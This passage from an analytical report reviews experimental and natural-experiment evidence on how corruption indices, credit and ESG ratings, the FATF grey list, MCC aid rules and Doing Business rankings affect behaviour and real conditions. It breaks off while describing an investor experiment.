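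Since people may not admit this, the interviewers asked it in two ways. In the first, called the crosswise model, the respondent considers two statements: that her mother was born in October, November or December, and that she would pay the bribe. She answers A if both or neither are true, and B if only one is. Her answer doesn't reveal whether she would bribe, but the researchers know that 26.4 per cent of mothers were born in those months. If a fraction π of a group would bribe, the fraction answering A is

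0.264π + 0.736(1 − π).

For example, if 63.7 per cent of a group answer A, π is 0.21. The interviewers also asked the question directly at the end of the interview. The researchers' preferred estimate combines the two answers. It assumes that everyone answers the crosswise question honestly and that nobody falsely claims to be willing to bribe.

| Method | Willing to bribe, no flyer | Willing to bribe, corruption flyer | Difference in points (95% interval) |
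|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 17% | 20% | 3 (0 to 6) |
| Crosswise question | 21% | 27% | 6 (−2 to 13) |
| Combined | 27% | 35% | 8 (1 to 15) |

Only the combined estimate clearly excludes zero. Assuming that people lie equally often in all three groups reduces the estimated effect to 5 points, with an interval from 1 to 9. The flyer about assault cases had no detectable effect with or without this assumption, so general annoyance with the state is an unlikely explanation.

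The combined estimates of willingness are higher than those from either question alone, which suggests that they depend heavily on the assumptions. Some respondents may have misunderstood the crosswise question and answered at random, which would push the estimated share towards 50 per cent. But that would happen in every group and shrink the difference between them, so it can't explain the flyer's effect. On balance, the experiment supports a modest real response in the self-fulfilling direction. It doesn't give a value for b, because that would require knowing how far the flyer changed people's beliefs and how many of those who say they would bribe an officer actually do. Of those who saw the corruption flyer, 76 per cent could recall what it was about, but this doesn't measure how far their beliefs changed.

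Nic Cheeseman and Caryn Peiffer instead ran an experiment with real money. Around New Year 2020, 1,200 residents of Lagos, Nigeria, played a short game on a tablet. Each player had 5 dollars and believed that a stranger elsewhere in the city had 5 dollars too. The player could pay a third party a bribe of 1.50 dollars to take the stranger's money, and so leave with 8.50. The stranger didn't exist, as the players learned afterwards. Before the game, five groups of 200 players each received a different message about corruption, and a sixth group received none. The messages covered how widespread corruption is, how religious leaders condemn it, the state government's successes against it, the need for local action, and the theft of citizens' taxes.

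In the group without a message, 41 per cent paid the bribe, against 48 per cent of those who received one. Given the size of the groups, the 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from roughly 0 to 15 points. The message that corruption is widespread raised the probability of bribing by 13 points, and the religious message raised it by 10. The other three messages had no statistically significant effect, even at the lenient 10 per cent level that Cheeseman and Peiffer use.

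The effect came mainly from people who already thought corruption was very common, a little over half of the sample. Among them, the religious message and the message that corruption is widespread each raised the probability of bribing by about 20 percentage points, and the messages about government successes and taxes each raised it by about 12. Among the others, no message raised it, and the tax message lowered it by 15 points. The agreement between messages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared all five with the same control group, which probably contained little more than 100 people who thought corruption was very common. If those people happened to bribe unusually rarely, every message would appear to increase bribery.

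Cheeseman and Peiffer also found that the messages did not change how common people thought corruption was. The messages may have worked, as they argue, by bringing corruption to mind. The mechanism that Corbacho and colleagues describe can't have played a part, because the third party in the game always accepts the bribe, so players don't need to guess whether it will. If reminders are enough to encourage bribery, news of an improved score could also encourage it among pessimists, as the message about government successes seems to have done.

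Other experiments found less of an effect. Peiffer and Grant Walton tested four messages on more than 1,500 people in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea. Three had no significant effect on attitudes to reporting corruption, and the fourth, which presented corruption as a local problem, made people more favourable to reporting it. In Jakarta, Peiffer found that messages made people more worried about corruption but had little effect on their willingness to report it. Researchers also disagree about whether lowering people's estimates of corruption reduces bribery. Cheeseman and Peiffer say that a poster campaign Nils Köbis and colleagues ran in the South African town of Manguzi had no effect on willingness to bribe. But *Unintended consequences of corruption indices* (Chapkovski, 2023) cites work by Köbis as evidence that people become less willing to take part in corruption when they think it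 is less common.

None of these researchers observed a real bribe. Survey respondents do not have to worry about arrest as a driver in San José does, and the Lagos players faced no risk at all. The players knew that a bribe would cost a stranger 5 dollars, and Cheeseman and Peiffer argue that this makes the game underestimate real bribery. They also point out that the bribery rate among players who saw no message, 41 per cent, is close to Nigeria's estimated rate of 44 per cent. This is weak support, because a larger or smaller prize would probably have changed the rate in the game.

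### How a published index affects trust

Chapkovski tested what people infer from a corruption index. In an online experiment in November 2021, 599 people from Moscow made guesses about residents of three Russian regions, Arkhangelsk, Moscow and Voronezh. One group of 200 saw each region's economic output per head, average age and inflation. A second group of 200 also saw each region's score on an index of everyday corruption, where a higher score means more corruption. The scores, from a survey already ten years old, were 17 for Arkhangelsk, 58 for Moscow and 81 for Voronezh.

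Participants then guessed how many out of 100 people in each region would report heads after a private coin toss, knowing that anyone who reported heads would earn an extra dollar. About 50 would actually get heads, so a guess of 72 implies that 22 of the 50 who got tails would lie. Without the index, the average guesses were 72.6 for Arkhangelsk and 72.1 for Voronezh. With it, they were about 66 and 71. Voronezh's average went from about 0.5 points below Arkhangelsk's to about 5 points above it, a change that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.002). Both groups were judging the same people, so the index must have caused the change.

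On average, opinions of Arkhangelsk improved while opinions of Voronezh barely moved, so the index seems to have helped the region with the good score more than it hurt the one with the bad score. Chapkovski's abstract instead describes the result as people overestimating dishonesty in the more corrupt region. In either case, participants used a bribery score to judge how honestly people report coin tosses, which resembles a halo effect that starts with a rating.

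The evidence on trust is weaker. Participants could send any part of 100 cents to a partner in each region. The researcher tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to send back. People who saw the index sent 7 cents less to Voronezh than to Arkhangelsk, and people who didn't see it sent 2 cents less. The difference between these gaps is not statistically significant (p = 0.105), although the abstract reports a loss of trust. The significant result comes from a third group, whose members chose which indicators to see. The 82 who chose the corruption index sent 11 cents less to Voronezh, and the others sent slightly more. But those who chose the index may have been more suspicious to begin with, since they weren't randomly assigned to see it.

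Moscow's score had no detectable effect on what Muscovites thought of other Muscovites. Chapkovski suggests that people already have firm views of their own region, and that national indices may also matter less than his results imply because people's views of countries are firmer. By the same reasoning, an investor with no experience of a country might be easier to influence than one who works there. Muscovites who had a few cents to send are also a poor substitute for investors. The section on case records covers an experiment on the World Bank's Doing Business ranks in which investors took part.

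### Whether earlier votes change later ones

Carry-over is easier to test because websites collect huge numbers of ratings. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a news site whose readers vote comments up or down. It covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. They gave randomly chosen comments a single up-vote or down-vote as soon as the comments appeared, and left the rest alone. The first reader to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up, and the comment's final score was 25 per cent higher on average. A down-vote had no lasting effect on average, because some readers followed it while others corrected it.

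The text of a comment doesn't change when its score does, so the result can't come from a real change in what was rated. But a higher score could attract different voters without changing anyone's opinion. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports an analysis of repeated observations of the same users to examine this. There was little sign that the false votes drew in different types of voter, but the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users. Experts don't choose which countries to rate by looking at the score, so the experiment would have little relevance to expert ratings if it had changed only who voted.

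On some sites, readers don't correct unfair down-votes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an experiment in which Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger randomly gave an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote to 93,019 new posts on Reddit, a large discussion site. Posts with an extra up-vote were 24 per cent more likely to reach the front page than posts without one, and posts with a down-vote ended with significantly lower scores. But Reddit shows high-scoring posts to more people, so a false vote affects how many readers see a post as well as what they think of it.

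### How far quality recovers from a false ranking

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, made a larger change than a single vote by reversing a whole ranking. On their website, 12,207 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some participants saw no information about popularity, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. Others saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In two separate copies of the market, the researchers reversed these figures partway through, so that the most popular song swapped rank and download count with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered.

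van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed these data to find out whether the false ranking could have lasted. Let p be the share of earlier downloads that went to the worse of two songs. Its lead lasts only if the next participant chooses it with a probability of at least p. In his example, 15 per cent of people would choose the worse option on their own, but 95 per cent of the first choosers happened to take it. If later people settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 per cent of them choose it and its share starts to fall.

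Halfway corresponds to w = 0.5 in the linear model. Under this rule the share eventually returns to 15 per cent, but slowly, because the early choices stay in the count. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1−w), where n is the total number of choices so far. For an excess of 80 points to fall to 8, n must therefore grow to 100 times its starting value, or 100,000 times if w = 0.8. An annual rating recovers faster because each new rating replaces the previous one. With w = 0.5, an error of 80 points falls to 5 in four years.

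In 20 of the 24 pairs of swapped songs, the reversal favoured the worse song. Van de Rijt found that the worse song's advantage then shrank in all 20 pairs, in both markets. In the most extreme pair, the swap put the best song in last place. Among the later half of participants, it already had more downloads than its rival, by 75 to 74 in one market and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the recovery was complete, which is why Salganik and Watts could find that most false popularity had become real while van de Rijt found that it was fading.

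Van de Rijt also looked at an earlier version of the experiment without false counts. The correlation between popularity and quality rose from the first half of downloads to the second in 15 of its 16 markets. He then ran his own, longer experiment, in which people recruited online chose between seven pairs of items, including wallpapers, pieces of music and election candidates. In every trial, the option that people preferred without outside information eventually took the lead.

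His results are reassuring about carry-over, with two reservations. First, he defines the better option as the one people choose when they can't see others' choices. If experts working independently would all make the same mistake about a country, their ratings would recover from a false score but return to that mistake. Second, downloads don't change how a song sounds, but a false low score could change conditions in the country. If it leads to more bribery, the ratings would return to conditions that have become worse.

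### Why experts might behave differently

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, and their reactions could overstate or understate those of experts. A country analyst usually knows far more about her subject than someone who votes on a comment in a few seconds, and she may have to defend her score to a reviewer. Both are reasons to expect earlier ratings to influence her less. But she can't observe a country's bribery directly, as a listener can play a song before judging it, and van de Rijt expects people to follow others more when they are uncertain. She may also find it safer to repeat a familiar score than to explain a new one to her clients.

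The number of raters also matters. Thousands of listeners corrected the song charts, whereas some of the CPI's sources use about five experts per country or fewer. If those few experts all rely on the same published score, there are no other ratings to offset theirs.

Van de Rijt uses Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s to show that a single dissenter can greatly reduce conformity. Participants had to match the lengths of lines after hearing several other people answer. They answered wrongly 37 per cent of the time when the others all gave the same wrong answer, but only 9 per cent of the time when one of the others answered correctly. If experts react similarly, showing them how much an index's sources disagree might weaken carry-over. This is a guess, though, because Asch's task had an obvious right answer.

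### What happens when the rated party pays the rater

Ratings can also be wrong because raters misreport what they know. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under the usual rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who could expect to lose the client by reporting a violation.

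For two years, the researchers changed the audit rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians checked the auditors' work by repeating a sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Independent teams measured pollution at plants in both groups so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels.

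Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time, so their incentives must have mattered more than their skill.

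Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules relative to the others, a statistically significant but imprecise estimate. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In the linear model, this is a real response. The regulator had received reports on all the plants before, but a plant had little reason to clean up while it could rely on a favourable report.

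Reported pollution rose while actual pollution fell, so anyone who saw only the auditors' reports would have concluded that pollution had got worse. The same could happen with a score on which higher is better. If a reform removes 20 points of upward bias and leads the rated parties to improve by 5, the published score falls by 15. A fall in ratings after a change in how raters work is therefore poor evidence that conditions have become worse.

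The researchers changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The reports also went to a regulator that could close a plant, and a published score without such a threat might produce a smaller response. The design also depended on instruments that could measure pollution directly. Comparable measurements of corruption are rare, although Benjamin Olken compared Indonesian villagers' beliefs about corruption in road projects with engineers' audits of the roads.

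## Natural experiments on investors, lenders and donors

A correlation between corruption scores and foreign investment doesn't show that any investor has read a score. Companies may have learned about bribery from their own staff or from competitors already in the country. Investment may also influence the scores, since an analyst who sees multinational companies opening factories may take it as a sign that the country is becoming less corrupt.

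A natural experiment can isolate the effect of the score, but it needs a comparison group that faced the same economic news without the change in rating. Investors must not have foreseen the change, or they will have moved their money early and a comparison around the date will miss their response. Testing whether actual conditions also changed requires a measure of them that doesn't come from the raters. Several events in the history of credit ratings come close to meeting these requirements, but researchers have mostly measured what happened to money rather than to actual conditions.

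### What investors learn from a rating

On 26 April 1982 the credit-rating agency Moody's divided its broad grades into finer ones, so that a bond rated A might now be rated A1, A2 or A3. It was the first time Moody's had refined its scale in its 73 years of rating. *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) treats this as a natural experiment because Moody's changed all the ratings at once, without advance notice, when the borrowers' risks had not changed.

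When a firm's new grade was better than investors expected, its debt rose in value and its shares fell. A disappointing grade had the opposite effects. The value of the firm as a whole did not change.

Shares can fall on good news because of how lenders and owners divide a firm's assets. Suppose the assets will be worth either 150 or 50 next year, with equal probability, and the firm owes 80. The lenders will get 80 or 50, which is 65 on average, and the owners will get 70 or nothing, which is 35 on average. If investors then learn that the assets will be worth either 120 or 80, the lenders will get 80 in both cases and the owners' average falls to 20. The assets are still worth 100 on average, but the lower risk has moved 15 from the owners to the lenders. Option prices fit this explanation. Kliger and Sarig found that traders expected smaller swings in a firm's share price when its grade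 was better than they had foreseen, and larger swings when it was worse.

Investors therefore treated the finer grades as news about risk. Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, also found a significant change in the yields of bonds that Moody's downgraded in the refinement. The value of the firms did not change, which is evidence against a large real response. If traders had expected a disappointing grade to raise a firm's borrowing costs and damage its business, they would have valued the whole firm lower. But a step within a broad grade is small, and larger changes could still do damage.

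Ratings can move prices even when they contain little that investors couldn't have found out themselves. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt study the first ratings of corporate securities, which John Moody published in a 1909 book. He gave letter grades to most listed railroad bonds. Public information largely explains his grades, and no regulation referred to them. Yet yields rose on bonds that he graded lower than their market prices implied. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for the bonds he rated, as one would expect if traders worried less about trading with someone better informed.

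Moody may have noticed weaknesses in the railroads' accounts that others had missed, or investors may have adopted his opinion. Their reaction to a new rating looks the same in both cases. To tell these apart, one would have to check whether the bonds he marked down went on to default more often than their old prices implied.

### Making a rating easier to see

In March 2016 the fund-rating company Morningstar began giving each fund one to five globes for sustainability. *Do Investors Value Sustainability*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of research on the launch, explains that the globes repackaged existing data on environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices for US mutual funds holding more than $8 trillion. The sustainability of the companies in those funds did not change on the day of the launch.

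Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability*, tested whether visibility alone affects where people invest by comparing monthly fund flows before and after the launch of the ratings. They found that investors withdrew a net total of more than 12 billion dollars from low-rated funds and put more than 24 billion into high-rated ones. These sums are about 0.15 and 0.3 per cent of the 8 trillion dollars, but they are larger relative to the funds that lost or gained the money.

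In the accompanying experiments, business students and online workers expected more sustainable funds to perform better, but Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that highly rated funds did. Some investors may therefore have taken a sustainability rating as a sign of future performance, like the participants in Chapkovski's experiment who used a bribery score to guess how honestly people would report a coin toss. Others may have valued sustainability itself.

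The launch is little evidence of a real response, because the investors were moving money between funds. A fund that buys existing shares pays another investor, and the company gets no new cash. Its managers may still care about the share price or about who owns the company, but flows into funds are not evidence that they do.

### Rules that tie money to a rating

Some investors have to act on a rating whether or not they believe it. Funds with an ESG mandate promise clients that they will favour companies with good practices, and a published rating is a convenient way to show that they do. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel compared five major ESG ratings in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023) and found that only the rating from MSCI, an index company, explains the holdings of such funds in the US.

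FaithInvest quotes figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 4,500 changes in the MSCI ratings of nearly 4,000 US companies. ESG funds owned 13.1 per cent less of a company two years after a downgrade than a month before it, and 17.1 per cent more two years after an upgrade. If these funds had held 2 per cent of a company's shares, they would hold about 1.7 per cent after a downgrade and 2.3 per cent after an upgrade.

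Fund managers who had learned something important about a company would probably not take two years to act on it, so Berg and his co-authors infer that managers use the MSCI rating mainly to comply with their mandates. The other four agencies also rate companies' ESG practices, but their ratings don't explain the funds' holdings. Unless MSCI is a much better judge of those practices than the others, compliance is a likelier explanation than the possibility that funds slowly notice the same worsening practices that lead MSCI to downgrade a company.

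Rating agencies' own rules provide a cleaner test. Agencies have had policies, known as sovereign ceilings, that keep a firm's rating at or below that of its government. Suppose a government and an exporter in its country both have an A, and a second exporter there has an A−. If the agency cuts the government to A−, it must also cut the first exporter, however good its accounts are, but it can leave the second exporter's rating unchanged.

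Almeida, Cunha, Ferreira and Restrepo (2017) compared these two kinds of firms in *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*. After a government's downgrade, firms at the ceiling faced a higher cost of debt, and they cut investment and borrowing more than similar firms below it. A debt crisis also hurts many firms directly, so the comparison would mislead if the crisis hurt firms at the ceiling more for reasons unrelated to their ratings. These firms start with the best ratings in the country, so one would normally expect them to cope better than the rest, but they may depend more on the state, for example because it owns some of them.

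Adelino and Ferreira (2014) found the same pattern among banks. Banks at the ceiling cut lending and raised loan rates more than similar banks below it. They also cut lending to foreign borrowers, so weak demand in their home countries is unlikely to be the cause. Adelino and Ferreira attribute the cuts to the banks' difficulty in raising wholesale and long-term funds after the mechanical change in their ratings.

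Upgrades can have real effects too. In 2010 Moody's recalibrated its scale for US municipal bonds, which raised some local governments' ratings for reasons unrelated to their finances. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, used these upgrades to show that local governments' financial constraints significantly affect local employment and growth.

A credit rating measures q, the borrower's ability to repay, rather than employment or investment. A city that borrows more after an upgrade may grow and collect more tax, but it also has more debt to service. A firm that invests less after a downgrade may earn less in future, but it may also owe less. These studies are good evidence that ratings affect the economy, but they do not determine the sign of b.

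### The money-laundering grey list

Experts also publish judgements of governments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It sends a team of about five experts to a country for roughly ten working days, and FATF members then debate the team's report. If they find serious weaknesses, they may put the country on a public "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. The listing doesn't formally restrict any transaction.

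Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimate that capital inflows are lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time of a listing, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.6 to 10.5. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell by similar amounts. Their data run from 2000 to 2017 and cover 81 countries, 28 of which the FATF listed.

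FATF lists countries because their regulation is weak, and weak regulation may also deter investors. Kida and Paetzold therefore started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and US interest rates. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to predict capital flows and again to predict a listing, and controlled for every variable that either run selected. This protects against leaving out an obvious common cause, but only if the data include it.

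A bigger problem is that the main estimate covers the three quarters before a listing as well as the three after, because banks may anticipate it, so the estimate includes any trouble that preceded the listing. The estimate is 4.8 per cent of GDP with one quarter on each side and 8.2 per cent with four. Listings make up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, used data on 45 listed countries and found smaller effects, with inflows falling by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also tested for a sudden break from the earlier trend in the quarter when FATF publishes its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Quarterly data can't fully separate the effect of publication from that of other events in the same months. Still, the smaller figures are more credible estimates of the list's own effect,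 because they are based on more listings and include a test of the publication date.

Lagarda and Verastegui use the way banks manage compliance to explain why a drop remains even though banks can follow the evaluation for months beforehand. Many banks use automated systems that classify countries by risk, and they typically update the classification only when FATF issues its official statement. A payment to the country may then need extra checks, or a bank may end its relationship with a local bank. The same mechanism fits an earlier finding by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, cited by Kida and Paetzold, that the number of payments to a country fell by 7 to 10 per cent after a listing, with no consistent change in payments out of it.

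When a country leaves the list, inflows recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks need time and money to rebuild relationships that they ended quickly. The linear model's assumption that a better rating undoes the effect of a worse one within a year is therefore too optimistic here.

Lagarda and Verastegui say their results don't show whether money laundering fell. They cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues' argument that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, which would be a presentational response. They also warn that people may reroute payments through informal transfer services or digital currencies, which the data on formal flows don't cover. If launderers do this more readily than other customers, the list could make laundering harder to detect even as less of it appears in banks' records.

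### A corruption indicator as a condition for aid

Donors have often ignored corruption when no rule required them to consider it. *Does Conditionality Work* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2011) reviews work by Alesina and Weder, who found no sign that less corrupt governments received more aid between 1975 and 1994. Isopi and Mattesini later found that Germany, France and Japan were among the donors that gave more to more corrupt countries, while Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom gave them less.

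The United States tried to tie aid to ratings through the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), which President Bush announced in 2002 and which began work in 2004. To qualify, a poor country had to beat the median of its income group on at least half the indicators in each of three categories. It also had to beat the median on the control of corruption score from the World Bank's WGI, however well it did on the other indicators. Among the 20 countries that had signed agreements by early 2010, the aid averaged 6 per cent of a year's GDP, and in Lesotho it came to 23 per cent. Other donors then gave more to these countries too.

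Johnson and Zajonc (2006) made the first systematic attempt to test whether governments responded, in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance*. They used breaks in the MCC's eligibility rules and compared reforms before and after the MCC was created. According to the inspector general of the US aid agency, USAID OIG (2018), they found that candidate countries improved about 25 per cent more indicators after the announcement than before, but considered the result inconclusive because they had so little data. Öhler and colleagues add that Johnson and Zajonc found no support for an effect on corruption.

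Öhler and colleagues, whose data ran to 2008, expected the incentive to be strongest in countries just below the median, because these could qualify with a modest improvement. They compared the 14 candidates in the second-lowest quarter of corruption scores with the other 48. The averages below are on the WGI scale, from −2.5 to 2.5, where higher scores mean better control of corruption. The gaps are calculated from these averages.

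| Year | 14 countries just below the median | 48 other candidates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | −0.75 | −0.66 | 0.09 |
| 2000 | −0.79 | −0.66 | 0.13 |
| 2002 | −0.91 | −0.62 | 0.29 |
| 2004 | −0.82 | −0.65 | 0.17 |
| 2006 | −0.76 | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| 2008 | −0.75 | −0.60 | 0.15 |

The 14 countries lost 0.12 points between 2000 and 2002 and gained 0.09 between 2002 and 2004, a swing of 0.21. The other countries swung 0.06 the other way. Öhler and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.27, which is highly significant, to the MCC's announcement. The same calculation gives 0.20 for 2004 to 2006 and 0.14 for 2006 to 2008. They think the incentive faded because the aid was slow to arrive and the budget stayed far below the promised 5 billion dollars a year.

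The calculation assumes that the 14 countries would otherwise have kept losing ground as fast as they did from 2000 to 2002. The longer series makes this doubtful. By 2008 they were exactly where they had been in 1998, and slightly further behind the other candidates. The MCC may have stopped a decline, or a temporary dip may have ended by itself. The choice of countries could even have produced part of the dip, because the researchers grouped countries by their 2002 scores, and an unusually bad score that year made a country more likely to fall below the median. Öhler and colleagues tested for this by grouping countries by their 2000 scores instead, and found no similar rebound by 2002. That is reassuring, but with groups this small the test could easily miss a rebound.

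The estimates also depend heavily on single countries. The largest, 0.36, compares the four years after 2002 with the four years before. Without the Solomon Islands, it falls to 0.24 and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. That country's score fell by 0.74 and then rose by 1.07, but the armed conflict there, which lasted until an Australian-led mission arrived in 2003, is a more obvious explanation than American aid.

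Other results do fit the idea that countries responded to the incentive. Countries far below the median, with little hope of qualifying, showed no clear improvement once the researchers left out Georgia. Countries just above it, which already qualified, seem to have made no extra effort to stay there. Öhler and colleagues suggest that these countries didn't expect the MCC to drop them.

Even if the MCC did raise these scores, the study can't show that officials took fewer bribes. The indicator measures perceptions, and the experts who supplied the ratings could read about each government's campaign to qualify. The largest effect had appeared by 2004, before the first aid agreement took effect in July 2005. Governments can pass laws and announce new agencies that quickly, and some can also discipline customs officers. Experience surveys from before and after 2002 would be much better evidence.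 At most, one can conclude from the study that a large reward may have improved the indicator in countries close to the threshold.

### From money to actual conditions

For small changes, the real response in the linear model is roughly

b = m × k + s,

where m is the extra money that one more point brings in, k is the effect of each unit of that money on conditions, and s is the direct effect of the score on the government's efforts. Suppose one more point attracts investment worth 0.1 per cent of GDP, and each 1 per cent of GDP improves conditions by half a point. The money then contributes 0.05 to b. If the better score also makes the government complacent, so that s is −0.1, b is −0.05, and the higher score makes conditions slightly worse even though investors responded as its publishers hoped.

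Most of the natural experiments concern m. Research on aid gives some idea of how uncertain k is. In the studies that Öhler and colleagues review, Alesina and Weder found that increases in aid tend to go with more corruption, Svensson found this only in ethnically divided countries, and Tavares found that aid goes with less corruption. If Alesina and Weder are right, a low score that drives donors away could reduce corruption by leaving officials with less to steal. If Tavares is right, the score could be self-fulfilling, and even a precise estimate of m would not settle which of these effects occurs.

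None of these estimates of m comes from the CPI, whose annual release is hard to study. Transparency International publishes every country's score on the same day, most scores move by only a point or two, and clients of the commercial risk firms have already seen some of the ratings used to calculate them. Bond prices might therefore barely move on the day of the release, even if a low score had kept investors away for years.

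Rounding could provide a better test. Countries with averages of 35.4 and 35.6 are published as 35 and 36, although the evidence about them is almost the same. A researcher could pool many such pairs across years and compare investment in the higher-scored and lower-scored countries. The effect of a single point would probably be too small to detect among the normal swings in capital flows, unless a bank or fund had a rule with a cut-off at that score.

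The other cases suggest which investors are likely to react to the CPI. A lender that already buys detailed risk ratings will learn little from it, while a small exporter with no other source may learn a good deal. Press coverage also makes the score hard to miss, and investors moved money in response to the Morningstar globes, which had little to recommend them besides being easy to notice. The reaction should be strongest where a compliance department or a donor has written a threshold into its rules, because its staff must act on the score even if they think it is wrong.

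## Case records of governments, universities and firms responding to ratings

Data on capital flows can show that money moved after a rating changed, but not how a minister or a university dean responded. Researchers study those responses through investigators' reports, interviews and administrative records. These sources also document a reaction that the linear model omits, *pressure on the rater*, which is an attempt to get a better score without changing either actual conditions or the evidence about them. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a reaction occurs, but it is poor evidence of how common the reaction is, because people investigate scandals and not uneventful years.

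### What Doing Business scored

From 2003 to 2019 the World Bank published Doing Business, an annual report on how easy governments make it to run a company. It grew from 5 topics and 133 countries to 12 topics and 190 countries, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Ten of the topics counted towards an overall ranking. They contained 41 indicators, such as the number of days it takes to register a company. For this data, the Bank's team sent questionnaires to lawyers, accountants and other professionals in each country.

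*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) shows that the World Bank chose to rank countries on ease of doing business to put pressure on governments. Bank staff wrote in 2005, "Once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The ranking rewarded almost any policy that cut the time or cost of a procedure. Trade unions objected that it ignored the effects of deregulation on workers, and other critics feared that faster building permits would mean weaker environmental checks.

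The index mostly recorded what the law required, which could differ from what companies experienced. Doshi and colleagues cite Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's comparison of the index with the Bank's own surveys of firms. In some low-ranked countries, firms obtained construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. Shortening a procedure on paper would help a country's rank but might not reduce the time firms waited.

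### Whether the ranking led to reforms

The World Bank put its first Doing Business data online in 2002, listed the best and worst performers in the 2005 edition and ranked every country in the 2006 edition. Doshi and colleagues looked for a break in 2006 in four measures of how hard it is to start a company, using data from 134 countries. All four were lower from 2006 on, but only two still showed a break after allowing for a steady downward trend. The number of procedures was about 2 per cent lower, which is a fifth of a procedure in the first year for a country that required 10, and the cost was about 5 per cent lower. Both results were significant only at the 10 per cent level.

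As they point out, the gradual introduction of the ratings would make any break harder to detect. A bigger problem is that the Bank ranked all the countries at once, leaving no unranked group to show what would have happened without the rankings.

By 2015, more than 50 governments had committees that used the World Bank's Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with these committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places in the ranking, while other countries made 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places. Each reform raised a country's rank by about 1.03 places if it had a committee and 0.55 if it didn't. Doshi and colleagues infer that the committees chose reforms with the ranking in mind. Countries with committees may also have made larger reforms, or governments already keen on reform may have been the ones that set up committees. Nobody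 recorded when each committee began its work, so we can't compare the same country before and after.

Officials often stated their motives openly. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries about the index. Officials in half the countries had named a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th, and his land minister said his ministry had issued a regulation in response to the Bank's survey. We can't tell from these stories how many governments ignored the index, since officials who ignore an index rarely mention it to journalists.

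India made the largest effort on record. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to lift the country from about 130th place in the World Bank's ranking to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the plan, a government department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. The government adopted many of them and cut the official time for registering a business from 27 days to 1. It also worked with the Bank to rank India's states on a 98-point reform plan. Modi's finance minister used the result to attack Nitish Kumar, the chief minister of Bihar, which had come 21st.

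Some of India's response to the Doing Business ranking was real, at least where companies did register faster. Rahul Gandhi, Modi's main opponent, said the government should ask Indians whether business had become easier for them. A survey of firms' experiences would have tested his point. Indian officials also lobbied the Doing Business team by listing the reforms they had made. Telling a rater about a reform she has missed makes her rating more accurate, so such lobbying counts as pressure only if officials ask for a better rating than the evidence supports.

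### How investors reacted to a rank

Modi presented the campaign as a signal to foreign investors. Doshi and colleagues recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States, about three-quarters of them portfolio managers, to test whether investors would respond to such a signal. All read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging market, actually India: growth of 7 per cent, inflation of 6 per cent, unemployment of 10 per cent and an income of 6,000 dollars per head. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another read that it ranked 130th, and the third saw no rank.

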